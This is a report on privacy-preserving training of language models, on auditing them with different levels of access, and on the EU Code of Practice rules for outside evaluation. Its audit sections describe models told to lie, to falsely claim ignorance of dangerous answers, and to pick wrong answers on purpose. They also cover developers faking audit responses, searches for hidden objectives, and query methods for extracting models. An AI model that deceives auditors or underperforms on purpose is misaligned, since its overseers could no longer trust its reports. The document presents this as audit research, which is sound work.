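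When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, its 1 billion weights made it the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of about one in 9 billion, where each protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences.

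Batches have to be this big because the noise doesn't grow with the batch, so averaging over more examples dilutes it. At VaultGemma's settings, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about 4 per cent of $C$. In a batch of 1,000 with the same $\sigma$, its length would be 19 times $C$, far longer than any real signal. Clipping each example's gradient separately also takes a lot of memory. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and Gupta, 2026) reduces this memory use by estimating the length of each gradient with random projections.

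The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2 from 2019, which has 1.5 billion weights. The table gives percentage scores.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

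Sinha and McKenna (2025) report in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The gap is widest in general knowledge, which fits the method, since DP-SGD keeps a model from learning facts that appear in few sequences. VaultGemma was still Google's main example in June 2026, when *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented the software behind it as a tool for fine-tuning on a company's own data.

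Private fine-tuning takes less compute than private training from scratch, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, not personal details the model may have memorised in its original training. Private fine-tuning can also greatly reduce the model's quality, as the accuracy figures in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) show.

| Model and task | No privacy | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
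|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, sorting news by topic | 90.1% | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 79.5% | 46.2% | 48.3% |
| VaultGemma, sorting news by topic | 90.7% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| VaultGemma, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 59.9% | 36.3% | 37.7% |

Raising $\varepsilon$ from 3 to 8 weakened the guarantee from a factor of 20 to nearly 3,000 and recovered 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points.

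In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured factual errors in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent for the model to know. They then had the model write articles from the titles and used software to check each claim against the real article. Before any fine-tuning, 32.9 per cent of the claims about AI topics were correct. Fine-tuning without differential privacy raised this to 37.7 per cent, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8 per cent at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6 per cent at $\varepsilon = 8$. So at $\varepsilon = 8$ the model had learned nothing measurable about these topics, yet it still wrote articles about them. Human graders also found more unsupported claims in the private model's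 output.

### How the choice of record matters

Sinha and McKenna explain that, in practice, VaultGemma's guarantee means that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model answers questions about it much as if it had never trained on that sequence. If many sequences mention the fact, they say, the model can generally supply it.

Under a rule called group privacy, the $\varepsilon$ for several records together is the number of records times the $\varepsilon$ for one. VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. A short document that appears seven times therefore has a joint $\varepsilon$ of 14, which corresponds to a factor of 1.2 million. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences, so its joint $\varepsilon$ is close to 200.

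The choice of record explains why two results about memorised text seem to conflict. Google prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, and the model never produced the next 50, even approximately. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for the non-private Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. With five tries per passage, the figures rose to 9.8 and 13.6 per cent.

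Diwan and colleagues couldn't check whether these passages were in VaultGemma's training data, but good guessing can't explain all of the results. In one case, the model completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of digits and letters that nobody could predict from the first half. These results don't violate the differential privacy guarantee, which covers single sequences. Because some people wrote hundreds of documents, a developer who wants to protect people needs a guarantee that covers everything one person contributed. Sinha and McKenna recommend this where developers can match data to users.

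### Limits on membership tests

Differential privacy directly limits how well anyone can tell whether a record was in the data. The definition applies to every set of outputs, including those that make a membership test return "yes", so

$$\text{true-positive rate}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

At $\varepsilon = 2$, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of sequences that were not in the training data can correctly flag at most 7.4 per cent of those that were. The bound holds for any test, including future ones, and even for an auditor who holds the weights. If the auditor initially gave a sequence a 1 per cent chance of being in the training data, the test result can raise that to at most about 7 per cent.

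At $\varepsilon = 8$, the bound allows a test that flags nearly every used record and only 1 per cent of the unused ones. Known attacks usually do much worse than this. Demelius and colleagues report that this gap led many practitioners to choose a high $\varepsilon$, assuming that the theory overstated the risk. That choice may leave records exposed if better attacks are developed.

Differential privacy protects a whole collection of records far less than it protects each record. If each record has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, then 1,000 records have a joint $\varepsilon$ of 100. Since $e^{100}$ has 44 digits, the definition places no practical limit on what the output reveals about them. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations in the example come from one hospital and all contain dangerous advice. Removing their influence could change the share by 10 points, a hundred times the noise. Dataset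 inference can therefore succeed even when each text has a strict guarantee.

A developer could hide a whole archive by treating each data source as one record. The model would then learn almost nothing that appears in only one source, which defeats the purpose of licensing a specialist archive.

### Architecture, weights and abilities

Google published VaultGemma's weights, and its technical report lists the design, including 26 layers and a hidden dimension of 1,152. The privacy guarantee still holds, because it covers the training sequences and assumes that outsiders have the weights. Because the guarantee doesn't cover the model itself, private training does not stop a user from measuring a model's hidden dimension, recovering its output matrix or training a student model on its answers.

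Experiments on small classifiers support this. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) added noise to a model's training data, with $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 1.1, and found that this neither prevented extraction nor noticeably changed the model's decisions. Noise in the training data can hide individual records while leaving a useful model that someone can copy.

Private training has the advantage that an auditor can send any number of queries, read activations or fine-tune the model without using more of the privacy budget. If the developer instead added noise to the answers, each query would use some of the budget, so the developer would have to limit the number of queries. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that DP-SGD defends against someone who holds the weights, which is more protection than a black-box service needs because it exposes only its outputs. This objection is weaker for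 an audit with white-box access.

### When the protected record is the whole model

A developer who wants to hide the model might ask for a verdict that is differentially private with respect to the model itself. The data set then has one record, the model, and any two models are neighbours. Suppose $S$ is a safe model and $U$ is an unsafe one. The definition requires

$$P(\text{fail}\mid U)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{fail}\mid S)+\delta$$

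If the audit wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, it can catch at most about 5.5 per cent of unsafe ones ($e^{0.1} \times 5$, ignoring the tiny $\delta$). An auditor who failed one model in 20 at random would catch 5 per cent.

| ε | Factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Most unsafe models an audit can catch with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.2% |
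| 1 | 2.7 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 36.9% |
| 2.944 | 19 | 95% |

To catch 95 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the audit needs $e^{\varepsilon}$ to be at least 95 ÷ 5 = 19, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 2.94. Better tests, more queries and cleverer noise cannot lower this minimum, because the proof uses only the definition of differential privacy. An auditor who always finds the right verdict and then reverses it at random 5 per cent of the time achieves the minimum.

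An audit exists to tell safe models from unsafe ones, but differential privacy for the model itself requires the verdict to be nearly the same for both. A correct verdict without noise has no finite $\varepsilon$, although it reveals only one bit. Counting bits is therefore more useful than differential privacy for limiting what a verdict reveals about a model.

Differential privacy becomes usable again if the record is smaller, such as the model's result on one test question. In a test of 1,000 questions, changing one result moves the score by 0.1 percentage points, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1 requires noise of only about 0.1 points. This noise obscures any single result but leaves the overall score accurate, so it does not hide the model's general ability.

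A compromise is to count two models as neighbours if their scores differ by at most one point. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this requires noise of about 10 points. For two models 30 points apart, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon = 3$, and a pass mark halfway between them would give the wrong verdict about 11 per cent of the time. The test could separate very unsafe models from very safe ones while hiding small differences that a competitor might care about, but its verdicts on models near the pass mark would be unreliable.

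### Noise near a classifier's decision boundary

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, tried to protect the model in another way, by adding noise only to the answers that help extraction most. Their method applies to classifiers with two possible labels, such as a model that sorts mushrooms into poisonous and edible. Someone copying such a model from its labels alone looks for the decision boundary, where the label changes, so Zheng and colleagues define a zone on either side of it. For each query, the software shifts every input up and down by a set amount. If any of these shifts changes the label, the query is in the zone, and the software reverses its answer with probability

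$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The probability of flipping an answer in the zone around the decision boundary is 16 per cent at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 46 per cent, close to a coin toss, at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. (Xian and colleagues give 48 per cent for the second case, but the formula yields 46.) The protected fact is whether two answers in the zone come from the same true label. Zheng and colleagues claimed that no number of queries would reveal the boundary more precisely than the width of the zone. *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, a later paper by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, extended the method to more than two labels.

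The claim fails if a user can repeat a question and get fresh noise each time. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the majority of eleven answers is wrong only about 0.4 per cent of the time. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 540 repeats are enough to be right 95 per cent of the time.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, turned this into an extraction method. They ran the equation-solving attack on logistic regression models, but sent each query many times and averaged the answers, doubling the number of repeats until the averages were precise enough. They tested models with 5 to 112 inputs, using $\varepsilon = 1$ for the boundary noise. In every data set, the copies agreed with the originals on over 80 per cent of test cases, close to the result with no protection. They attributed this to the fixed $\varepsilon$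 per query, which lets the total $\varepsilon$ grow without limit.

The algorithm that Zheng and colleagues published handles exact repeats by storing its first reply to each query and returning it every time. But a user could change an input by a billionth and get a reply with fresh noise, while the true label would almost always stay the same. To prevent this, the software would have to recognise near-identical queries from all accounts and give them the same answer.

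Yan and colleagues propose lowering $\varepsilon$ as a user's queries reveal more about the model. This held the accuracy of copies to between 50 and 60 per cent, though they admit that it only slows extraction. It suits audits badly, since auditors send many queries and would soon get the noisiest answers. An auditor who checks how a lender's model treats borderline applicants would be asking from the start about the cases that get noisy answers.

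### Testing a developer's privacy claim

When a developer says that it trained a model with $\varepsilon = 2$, an auditor can test the claim by turning the bound on membership tests around. The auditor plants a distinctive record in the training data of some runs and not others, then guesses from each trained model whether the record was there. If the guesses are too good for an $\varepsilon$ of 2, the claim is false. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, give the usual formula:

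$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\alpha}{\beta},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\beta}{\alpha}\right\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms and $\beta$ the rate of misses. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the highest values of both that fit the data. If these are 5 per cent for false alarms and 40 per cent for misses, $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln(0.6/0.05)$, or 2.5, which refutes the claim of 2.

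This takes many training runs, and nobody can afford even 1,000 for a large language model. Suppose an algorithm offers no privacy at all, and the auditor guesses correctly in all of 1,000 runs, half with the planted record. The true rate of each kind of error could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, so the auditor can prove only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 5.

Steinke and others developed a test of differential privacy claims that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many planted records, tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data, and then guesses the coin tosses from the finished model. If $\delta$ is zero, each guess is right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 73 per cent at $\varepsilon = 1$. With 1,000 guesses, about 770 correct ones would be strong evidence against a claim that $\varepsilon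 = 1$. The auditor may also decline to guess on records where the evidence is weak.

The guesses all come from the same model, so they aren't independent, which makes the statistics harder. Earlier one-run methods gave estimates well below the true $\varepsilon$ for algorithms with $\delta$ above zero. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) closed this gap for several standard algorithms by describing privacy with a curve of achievable error rates instead of a single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair, and by accounting for how the auditor picks the most confident guesses.

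Real training is harder to test. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, conclude that audits of DP-SGD that are both cheap and precise are still far off. One reason is that the theory assumes an attacker who sees the weights after every training step, while an auditor usually sees only the final model. An audit that finds an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.5 therefore can't confirm a claimed value of 2 or rule out a true value of 10. A dishonest developer could also delete the planted records before training, which would make its model look perfectly private.

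Auditors can also look for mistakes in the code. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy software on two neighbouring data sets, replaying the first run's random outputs in the second. Any difference between the runs that the software hasn't accounted for is a leak. One of their example programs counts records, doubles the count and adds noise suited to a change of 1. An extra record changes the doubled count by 2, so the true $\varepsilon$ is twice the stated one.

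They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries:

- In SmartNoise, one function removed extreme values from the data and then calculated its result from the original data anyway.
- Synthcity could set its noise to zero under certain settings.
- The MOSTLY AI engine ran two noisy calculations on the same column and counted only one of them, so the real $\varepsilon$ could be double the reported figure.
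- Opacus, a popular library for DP-SGD, used the exact size of the private data set when setting up training, which matters mostly for small data sets.

The researchers found no violation in JAX Privacy, the library that supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise. However, their tests can miss bugs, and the researchers stopped testing each program once they found one. The method requires the source code but not the private data, since a made-up table of 200 rows was enough to expose these bugs. An outside auditor could therefore check a developer's privacy software without seeing any training records, but would then need proof, such as an enclave's attestation, that the developer had trained the model with that software.

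## What the limits cost an audit

A limit on what auditors receive can ruin one audit and barely affect another. Goyal and colleagues measured these differences in a November 2026 study by simulating auditors that trained probes to carry out three audits. The researchers varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could send and how many weights the probe had, and ran each combination 64 times.

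### Fairness, manipulation and lies

In the fairness audit, sending 100 queries instead of 4 brought the auditor's estimate of the gap between two groups 4 to 10 percentage points closer to the true gap, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 weights. A larger probe brought it 2 to 10 points closer. Seeing the classifier's internals brought it only 1 to 3 points closer, because the gap is a difference between two averages of answers, which the auditor can estimate from the answers alone.

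A larger probe helps partly because of how the researchers prepared the data. They gave the probe the distance between every pair of queries, which turned 100 queries into 5,450 numbers, far too many for the smallest probes to use. An auditor who subtracts one average from the other doesn't need a probe.

In the manipulation audit, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's response to a different input. For example, if a lender's model rejected an applicant, the developer could show the auditor the response for a similar applicant whom the model accepted. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers for this audit. For each query, the simulated developer chose a nearby input that received the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

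The probe had to tell these substitutes from honest responses. Its success is measured by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries they sent. Seeing the logit as well raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. That average includes auditors who sent only one query per classifier and did little better than chance. For auditors who saw more than the answer, extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

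Cheating was much easier to catch when the developer picked the closest input with the opposite answer and ignored confidence. The substitutes then had scores near zero, and the logit alone was enough to detect nearly all of them.

In the lie-detection audit, a user asked each of the four language models whether a statement was true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. A hidden instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. One model lied that Bishkek was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The table gives the largest probe's average AUC for 100 and 3,000 recorded replies.

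| What the auditor saw | Four models, 100 replies | Four models, 3,000 replies | Mistral, 100 replies | Mistral, 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Text and a summary of the logprobs | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

On average, 100 replies with access to one hidden layer were more useful to the auditor than 3,000 replies without it. The extra replies made up for the missing layer on Mistral, the smallest of the four models, and the two options were about equally useful on Gemma. A rule that sets the same level of access for every model could therefore be too generous for one and too strict for another.

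The text-only scores understate what a well-informed auditor could do. The probe received each text as a short list of numbers computed from its word counts, and had no geographical facts to check it against. The lies were wrong answers to factual questions, so an auditor with an encyclopaedia could have spotted most of them by reading the replies. Access to hidden layers is more useful when the auditor can't check the answer, for example when a model claims not to know something.

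The researchers also tested this harder case, using probes trained only on the first kind of lie. In one new test, users stated a harmful purpose and asked whether the model knew the answer to a dangerous question, and some models falsely said no. In another, models chose a wrong option on purpose, and in a third, they misdescribed their own character. With 3,000 replies and every layer, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones.

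Deeper access sometimes improved detection of the new lies and sometimes worsened it. On false claims of ignorance, it raised the AUC for Qwen from 0.63 to 0.87. On deliberately wrong choices, the AUC for Llama fell from 0.57 with logprobs to 0.49, no better than guessing, when the probe also had hidden layers. When the probe used hidden layers, training it on 3,000 replies instead of 100 slightly lowered its average score on new lies. The probe had probably learned details of the training lies, such as traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of lie may therefore gain little from access to more layers.

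### How far the small models can stand in for large ones

The classifiers in the first two audits had five inputs and 865 parameters each, and were trained on artificial data. The fairness result should still carry over to large models, because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap. But with a language model, the auditor must first turn each written answer into a yes or no, and mistakes in that step could matter more than the number of queries.

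The manipulation result depends more on the set-up. The researchers tested one kind of cheating on networks so small that the auditor could see every neuron. A developer of a language model could instead swap in a safer model for the test, and an auditor might detect that from the directions of the model's scores without seeing any hidden layer. A developer could also invent activations. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer, because the activations would have to be consistent across many layers, but they did not test it.

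The lie-detection audit used real language models, but only for short replies in single exchanges. Frontier models now work on tasks for hours and reason at length before they answer. Goyal and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for such models and for other audits. They also note that another method might do better with the same access, so their scores are lower bounds on what that access allows.

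### Releasing less than a full layer

The study also contains evidence about a compromise between opening a layer and closing it, although the researchers didn't design it for that purpose. To keep the probes small, they averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply, then used a fixed table of random numbers to compress the average from between 5,120 and 8,192 entries to 256.

They measured the effect of this compression by training a simple classifier on both versions. With compression, the AUC for the hidden layer nearest the output fell from 0.994 to 0.971 for Mistral and by less than 0.01 for each of the other models. The developer could compress the data before releasing anything. For 3,000 replies of 50 tokens each, at 16 bits per number, the auditor would receive about 1.5 megabytes instead of 2.5 gigabytes. The released numbers would vary in at most 256 directions, so they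 would not reveal the model's hidden dimension if it is larger than 256.

A summary of logprobs can be small too. The probes in this study used eight numbers per reply, including the average and lowest log-probability and a measure of how evenly the model spread probability across possible words. The researchers calculated these numbers by running finished replies back through the model. Membership tests work the same way, so a developer could block them by computing the summary only for replies that the model had just written.

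Both compromises suit an audit whose method is settled. An auditor who is still exploring would not know which summary to ask for.

### Other evidence for deeper access

In the 2025 auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, the team that found the hidden objective had both the weights and the training data, so the game does not show which mattered more. The teams' differing skill could also explain some of the difference in their results.

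Other results support the same conclusion but are less dramatic. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which deception probes that used a model's internals only slightly outperformed methods that used its text. Charnock and colleagues cite tests on open models in which access to the internals revealed harmful abilities that ordinary questions had missed. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so most of this evidence comes from models whose weights were already public.

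Logprobs can also make an audit more precise, which Charnock and colleagues count among the main benefits of grey-box access. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. An auditor who samples one answer sees only right or wrong, while an auditor with logprobs can read $p$ directly. For a test of $N$ randomly chosen questions, the variance of the average score is

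$$\text{sampled answers: } \frac{\text{Var}(p)+\text{mean of }p(1-p)}{N}, \qquad \text{logprobs: } \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{N}$$

If $p$ is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, the variance of $p$ is 0.04 and the mean of $p(1-p)$ is 0.17. A test of 100 questions with logprobs is then as precise as one of 525 questions without them. Logprobs can therefore reduce the number of answers a developer has to reveal, although they expose other secrets. They don't reduce it if the model is always certain, because $p(1-p)$ is then zero. They also help less with models that reason first, because the final answer depends on the reasoning, which the auditor still has to sample several times.

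### The case for safeguards

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers can safely give auditors deep access by combining technical, legal and physical safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes a similar position, and Charnock and colleagues list possible safeguards. Evaluators can use an interface that runs their analysis while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and logs can record what each evaluator did. The legal safeguards are mainly non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules for the test. Physical safeguards include supervised reading rooms and background checks. Inspectors in finance and medicine already work under similar rules.

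These safeguards are good at controlling who gets in and which files they take out, but they do less to protect secrets contained in the approved outputs. An interface can keep every weight on the developer's servers and still return enough activations for someone to reconstruct a layer, a risk that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. The threat of a lawsuit helps deter a contractor from exploiting this gap, but not an inspector from a rival state. Charnock and colleagues also note that enclaves need to become more efficient and easier to use before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

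### The case against mandatory deep access

The clearest objections come from two submissions about drafts of the European Union's Code of Practice, a set of voluntary rules that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Both are in the German parliament's register of lobbyists and present model developers' side, but neither names its author. According to Lobbyregister (2026), the organisation registered as R002153 sent the earlier one to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025.

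The submission *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objects to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access. It argues that the usual practice is to admit selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. It recommends involving outsiders in other ways, such as rewarding people who report faults.

The European Commission published the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 11 March 2025 (European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025)). *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* then asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional and to drop the emphasis on grey-box and white-box access. Its main argument, which did not concern trade secrets, was that the science of evaluation is young, few outsiders are qualified, and there is no agreed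 way to judge whether their tests are valid. It also argued that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing. The submission would encourage outside assessment only when a model adds new risks and its developer lacks the expertise to assess them and can find a qualified assessor.

The shortage of qualified assessors is real, and Goyal and colleagues' results on unfamiliar lies support the point that methods are immature. But a rule that depends on the developer's lack of expertise would exempt the largest companies, which build the most capable models. Outside auditors also check the developer's conclusions, and more expertise inside the company doesn't replace that. Rewards for reporting faults are also weak because most participants can use only the public product. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, lobbied for the opposite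 rule, and its entry in the same register asks for the Code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties.

### What the European Code requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text of the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign the Code must give evaluation teams, including outside ones, "adequate access" to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safety measures. Developers must also take suitable security measures when they grant this access.

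The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as whatever developers of such models accept as best. If no developer gives outsiders access to activations, best practice does not include that access. An opening passage limits this loophole by stating that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art.

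The final text still requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. These exceptions resemble two of the three conditions in the third-draft submission, but the third, an exemption for developers with enough expertise of their own, is not in the final text.

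Some of the Code's other rules affect the limits in earlier sections. The Code lists output rate limits as a way to keep weights from leaking through an interface, so a cap on an evaluator's tokens fits the Code well. But developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission, so a developer would need consent to compare an evaluator's traffic with a test plan. For models already on the market, developers normally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. That rule would probably not cover an invited investigation of internal systems, such as METR's work at OpenAI.

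The Code also gives 20 business days as a suitable length for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Three proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that turn the Code's three standards into concrete lists. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Standard in the Code |
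|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, raw reasoning traces, versions without safety training, safety filters switched on or off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, statements about internal test results | Best practice |
| AL2 | Logprobs, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Details of how the developer ran its own tests | State of the art |
| AL3 | Logits, activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom training formula | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports | More innovative |

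Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more at AL3. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible for frontier companies today and unlikely to cause serious security problems. They warn that meeting the "best practice" standard may not be enough to comply with the Code, and they expect the levels to change as companies' practices change.

The levels give regulators and developers a common vocabulary, but they rank access by how deeply it reaches into the model, which is a poor predictor of which secrets leak. A developer worried about distillation has the most to lose at AL1, where the evaluator sees full reasoning traces and answers without refusals. AL2 adds logprobs and control over sampling, so a developer that wants to protect its output matrix should exclude logit bias from that access. A better access agreement would name the outputs an audit needs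 and the secrets they could reveal.

### Three sample audits

A tight token budget works well for a refusal test, because the first few dozen tokens usually show whether the model refused. But some models start by refusing and then comply, and some comply with useless answers. The auditor could catch these cases by reading a small random sample of complete answers under closer supervision.

Auditors searching for hidden objectives don't know beforehand which layer, prompt or training document will matter, and they choose each test based on what they have just found. Requiring the developer to approve their code in advance therefore works badly. It is more practical to let a few people explore freely on the developer's premises and control what they take away. This protects the files, but the auditors will still remember what they saw.

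An arbiter like the one Maini and colleagues propose could test a training-data claim and release only the verdict.

| Audit | Outputs needed | What could leak | Limit that fits | What the audit loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | The first tokens of thousands of answers, and a sample of complete ones | Ways around the safeguards, some dangerous instructions | A token budget, with supervised reading of the sample | Late compliance in answers outside the sample |
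| Search for hidden objectives | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning, reasoning traces and training data | Inner layers, abilities, memorised text, training methods | On-site work on the developer's machines, with a reviewed report | Outsiders' ability to repeat the work, and any evidence the developer removes |
| Check of a training-data claim | Log-probabilities for the disputed texts and for comparable unused ones | Other sources in the training data | An arbiter, a fixed set of texts and a single verdict | Detail for an appeal, and confidence in a negative result |
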